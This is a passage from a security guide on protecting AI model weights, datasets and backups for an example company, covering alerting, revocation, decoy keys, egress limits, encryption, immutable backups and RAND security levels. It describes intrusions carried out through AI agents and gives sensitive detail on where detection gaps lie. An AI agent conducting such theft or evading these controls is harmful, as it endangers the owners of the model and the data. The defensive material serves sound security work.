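A person's normal access is harder to define from past averages. An evaluator may read ten checkpoints on Monday and none for the rest of the month, so a rule based on last week's average would raise an alarm every time real work began.

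In the November 2025 case that Brucato and Clark describe, the intruder used a different IP address for each request, so a rule that counted requests per address would have detected very little. Alerts should therefore group requests by credential, including requests made through roles assumed with that credential. Elastic's rules for AWS check for related signs, such as a long-lived key used from a new address or a temporary credential used from several.

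Agent-driven intrusions make alerts harder to sort because they produce so many. Elastic reports about 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion between 9 and 13 July. It suggests silencing routine noise, such as repeated software installations on build machines, while keeping alerts for credential theft and unusual destinations, even when an approved AI agent triggers them. That advice suits a company like Larkmoor, where an intruder would probably act through a program the company trusts.

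Elastic also lists behaviors that may reveal an agent, including repeating an action that has already succeeded and following a skilled step with a meaningless command. Tired people do both, so these signs are more useful for interpreting other alerts than for blocking anyone.

### Automatic revocation and the cost of false alarms

The Hugging Face intrusion continued over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This would still have been too slow in the November case, where the intruder became an administrator in eight minutes. A responder woken at night can easily need ten minutes to log in and understand the alert, so a program has to respond first.

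Cancelling the stolen key may not be enough. On AWS, temporary sessions already started by assuming a role can continue after the key is cancelled, so the response has to end those too. The November intruder also made new keys for four existing users and created a new user with full administrator rights, any of which would have let them back in. A script they left in the victim's storage could have let people without AWS credentials into a rented machine. An automatic response therefore needs to block everything the suspect credential has created or changed, including machines.

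False alarms limit how far a company can automate this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Larkmoor's programs and staff start 2,000 sessions a day and that a rule wrongly flags one in a thousand. The team will get two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If intruders get in twice a year and the rule catches both, only one alarm in 366 will be real.

If each alarm automatically canceled a credential, a training machine that lost its credential would fail when it next tried to save a checkpoint, wasting about eight hours of work, unless its program was written to wait and try again. A serving machine could keep running with the model already in its memory, but would fail if it had to restart. After a few such interruptions, somebody would probably turn the automatic response off.

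Larkmoor could reserve automatic cancellation for events that almost never have an innocent cause, such as a serving machine's credential creating an administrator key. When the signs are less certain, the program could block further reads of the most sensitive files for half an hour and call a person. It should be able to remove permissions but never grant them, because an intruder might take it over.

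Reducing the number of legitimate reads also makes suspicious ones easier to recognise. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access then expires automatically. A thief with one employee's account would still need the second person's approval, and any read without it would justify an immediate alarm.

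Owners can also limit some losses in advance. Brucato and Clark recommend organisation-wide rules that allow only certain AI models and machine types, whatever permissions an individual user has. These rules could prevent much of the bill from stolen model access, but they wouldn't protect a dataset.

### Decoy files and keys

An owner can put decoys inside its own account as an alarm, because someone who opens one has probably either made a mistake or broken in. The honeybucket researchers used decoys to study strangers. RAND includes effective decoys at its third security level, and Anthropic also uses them.

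Backup programs, virus scanners and the software that compiles the inventory can also set off the decoy's alarm if they open every file they can find. If the owner sets the alarm to ignore the backup program, an intruder who takes over that program can open the decoy unnoticed.

A decoy access key avoids most of this trouble. It belongs to an isolated account with no rights, so the cloud provider recognises the key but lets its holder do nothing. A backup program may copy the file containing the key but wouldn't normally use it. An intruder who tries the key will set off an alarm, even if they do so days later from their own computer. It makes sense to keep the key among configuration files, since intruders in the published cases usually looked for credentials early. It shouldn't be in a folder that the training program reads, or it may end up in a dataset.

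If no decoy sets off an alarm, that is only weak evidence that there was no intruder. The November intruder's program listed only the first five buckets, so it would have missed a decoy in the sixth. An intruder who already knows the address of the final weights may open nothing else.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system, or how fast. It is most useful for large models, which are more likely to exceed the cap or take a long time to copy out.

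A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it out takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second and about 31 hours at ten megabits per second.

| File | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor's adapter | 0.1 GB | Under 1 second | 8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Larkmoor's final weights | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 19 minutes | 3 hours |
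| One of Larkmoor's full checkpoints | 98 GB | 13 minutes | 2 hours | 22 hours |
| A model with 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 3 hours | 31 hours |
| A frontier model of two terabytes | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 18.5 days |

These times assume that the thief needs the whole file at its full size, that nothing else uses the connection, and that the limit applies to the total data leaving the system. They leave out the small amount of extra data that every transfer needs. They also assume that all traffic passes through the point where the limit applies. A cloud storage service normally answers requests directly over the internet, so a limit on Larkmoor's own network would have no effect unless the bucket refused requests from everywhere else.

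The right limit on transfer speed depends on how quickly the owner can react. If Larkmoor can reliably stop a transfer within an hour, a limit of about 31 megabits per second would keep the full 14 gigabytes from leaving in that time. If nobody looks at alerts between Friday evening and Monday evening, the limit would have to be about 0.4 megabits per second, which is too slow for most work. For the larger model, the limit over the same three days would be about 4.3 megabits per second. A company should set its limit well below these figures, because part of a model or dataset may also be worth something.

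Even at ten megabits per second, an intruder could copy out the adapter in 80 seconds and an access key in no noticeable time. Larkmoor's most valuable training is in small files, so narrow permissions and fast alerts will do more than an egress limit. The limit also has no effect on an intruder who runs the model or searches the data inside the company's own account.

Legitimate transfers face the same delay. Larkmoor makes about three full checkpoints a day during training, or 294 gigabytes. Copying them all to another region would need a constant 27 megabits per second, so the copies would never catch up under a limit of 10 megabits per second. The company could apply the limit only at the outer edge of the system that holds the weights, and let two people approve a separate route for releases and backups. That route would also need careful protection.

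Text answers are much less of a problem. An answer of 750 words takes up about five kilobytes, so ten megabits per second would carry roughly 250 answers a second. A service that produces images or video would reach the limit far sooner. This may be one reason the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it.

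Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" egress limits around the systems that hold its weights. It called them more experimental than most of its controls and did not publish the permitted speed. According to Anthropic, unusual use of the connection can reveal a possible theft, and security systems can then block the traffic. The company expects eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken through much of its other security would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being noticed.

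Anthropic also reports an immediate benefit from setting the limits. It had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A smaller company could get this benefit by measuring its outgoing traffic, before slowing any of it.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group preparing defences against the most capable states, proposes a stricter design in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The weights would stay in enclosures with a physical limit on outgoing data, and any larger transfer would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. The group acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and is asking developers for other ways to do it.

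### Encryption and the right to decrypt

The large cloud providers encrypt stored files by default. This protects the data if somebody steals a disk from the data centre, or if the provider discards one without erasing it. Encryption during transfer protects a file from anyone who intercepts it.

Encryption by the storage service doesn't help much against a stolen credential. The service decrypts a file for anyone who presents a credential with permission to read it, so a thief with the training machine's credential gets the same readable checkpoint as the training machine.

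Owners can get more protection by controlling the encryption key themselves. A program then needs permission to read the file and separate permission to use the key. Larkmoor could let its backup program copy encrypted checkpoints without being able to decrypt them, and use different keys for raw notes and weights. It could also disable a key in an emergency, which would make every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including copies the team had forgotten. Copies someone had already decrypted would stay readable.

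This separation disappears if one credential has both permissions, and a small team may well set it up that way to avoid errors. Training and serving machines need both permissions because they work with readable weights. RAND's recommendations from its second level up include keeping all encryption keys in a dedicated management system, but an intruder who takes over a machine with access to that system can also use it to decrypt files.

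RAND recommends confidential computing at its fourth level. The hardware protects data while a program works on it and can check which program is running before releasing a key. Many of RAND's experts independently called this an important next step, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For example, some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell processors depends on a secure area in the machine's main processor, and suppliers generally don't claim that their products withstand physical attacks.

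Encryption also does not protect data from destruction. Ransomware can encrypt a file that is already encrypted, and an intruder who deletes the owner's encryption key makes the data unreadable to everyone. AWS reduces the second risk by waiting at least seven days before it deletes such a key.

### Backups that nobody can alter

Clark advises companies to keep copies of their production models offline or in a form that nobody can change. In his report on ENCFORGE, ransomware that targets model files, he points out that companies often keep several versions of a model on shared storage, where one attack can encrypt all of them. If a vector index is stored there too, the owner can't rebuild it until its source documents are restored.

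Larkmoor's final weights, adapter, vector index and last full checkpoint total about 120 gigabytes. At typical prices, storing one copy would cost about three dollars a month. Clark puts the cost of rebuilding a typical customised model at $75,000 or more. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the backup costs far less than rebuilding. Larkmoor should also save the cleaned dataset, the original handbooks and the training code.

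The backup belongs in a separate account with its own administrator. Larkmoor's programs should be able to add files there but not read, replace or delete them. The company can also lock the backup against deletion, as it could its final weights. In the strictest S3 mode, even the account's owner can't shorten the lock. A second copy isn't enough if it is in the same account or automatically repeats every change to the original, because an attack on the first copy could quickly damage the second.

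The retention period should be longer than an intruder might go unnoticed. METR took about three weeks to notice the theft of its model credits, so a company that kept only last week's backup might find that its only backup contained the damage. It could instead keep weekly copies for a few months. Larkmoor may have a legal duty to erase a pet owner's details while a lock still prevents deletion, so it should lock the raw notes for only a short time, if it needs to back them up at all.

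Every backup is another copy that could be stolen, so it belongs in the inventory and needs the same alerts as the original. The team should also practise restoring it. For a model, that means loading the restored weights, running a fixed set of prompts and comparing the outputs with earlier ones, because a file of the right size may still be damaged or belong to a different version.

### RAND's five levels and where developers stand

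RAND combines many of these controls in its security levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Limited access to weights; a record of who used them |
| 2 | Most professional opportunists | Control of copies; managed encryption keys; logs that nobody can edit |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people; software that makes weights hard to copy; decoys |
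| 4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage; speed limits built into hardware; confidential computing |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network; eight independent layers of security |

RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams and warns against treating them as a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed enormously about the top two. Some thought the third level would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously obstruct a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit access to a few dozen people. RAND concluded in 2024 that the fifth level wasn't yet achievable.

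The levels apply to the weights of frontier models, so they don't fit Larkmoor exactly. The second level would be a reasonable target for its release bucket, but it doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. The raw notes may need stronger protection than the weights.

Developers seldom say which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security* says that none do so publicly and offers only a personal estimate. Anthropic uses its own scale, and in May 2025 it announced that it was applying the third level to Claude Opus 4. That level is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and terrorist organisations, which makes it similar to RAND's third level. However, it doesn't cover insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights, whereas RAND's level covers insiders more generally. Anthropic judged its own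 compliance, although it had also used outside auditors. It said that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, and that it wasn't claiming total protection.

In March 2026, the fifth level was still a goal. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach it within six months of deciding to do so. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, but that doesn't commit either company to it. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts, and they doubt that private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

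### Legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that covers several topics, including how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. Developers choose their own controls, but one that doesn't follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. Under the EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, signatories should keep a register of where unreleased weights are stored, monitor access to them and encrypt them in storage and transit, or take equivalent measures. Larkmoor's model is far too small for either set of rules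 to apply, but the company may still have duties under privacy laws for its raw notes.
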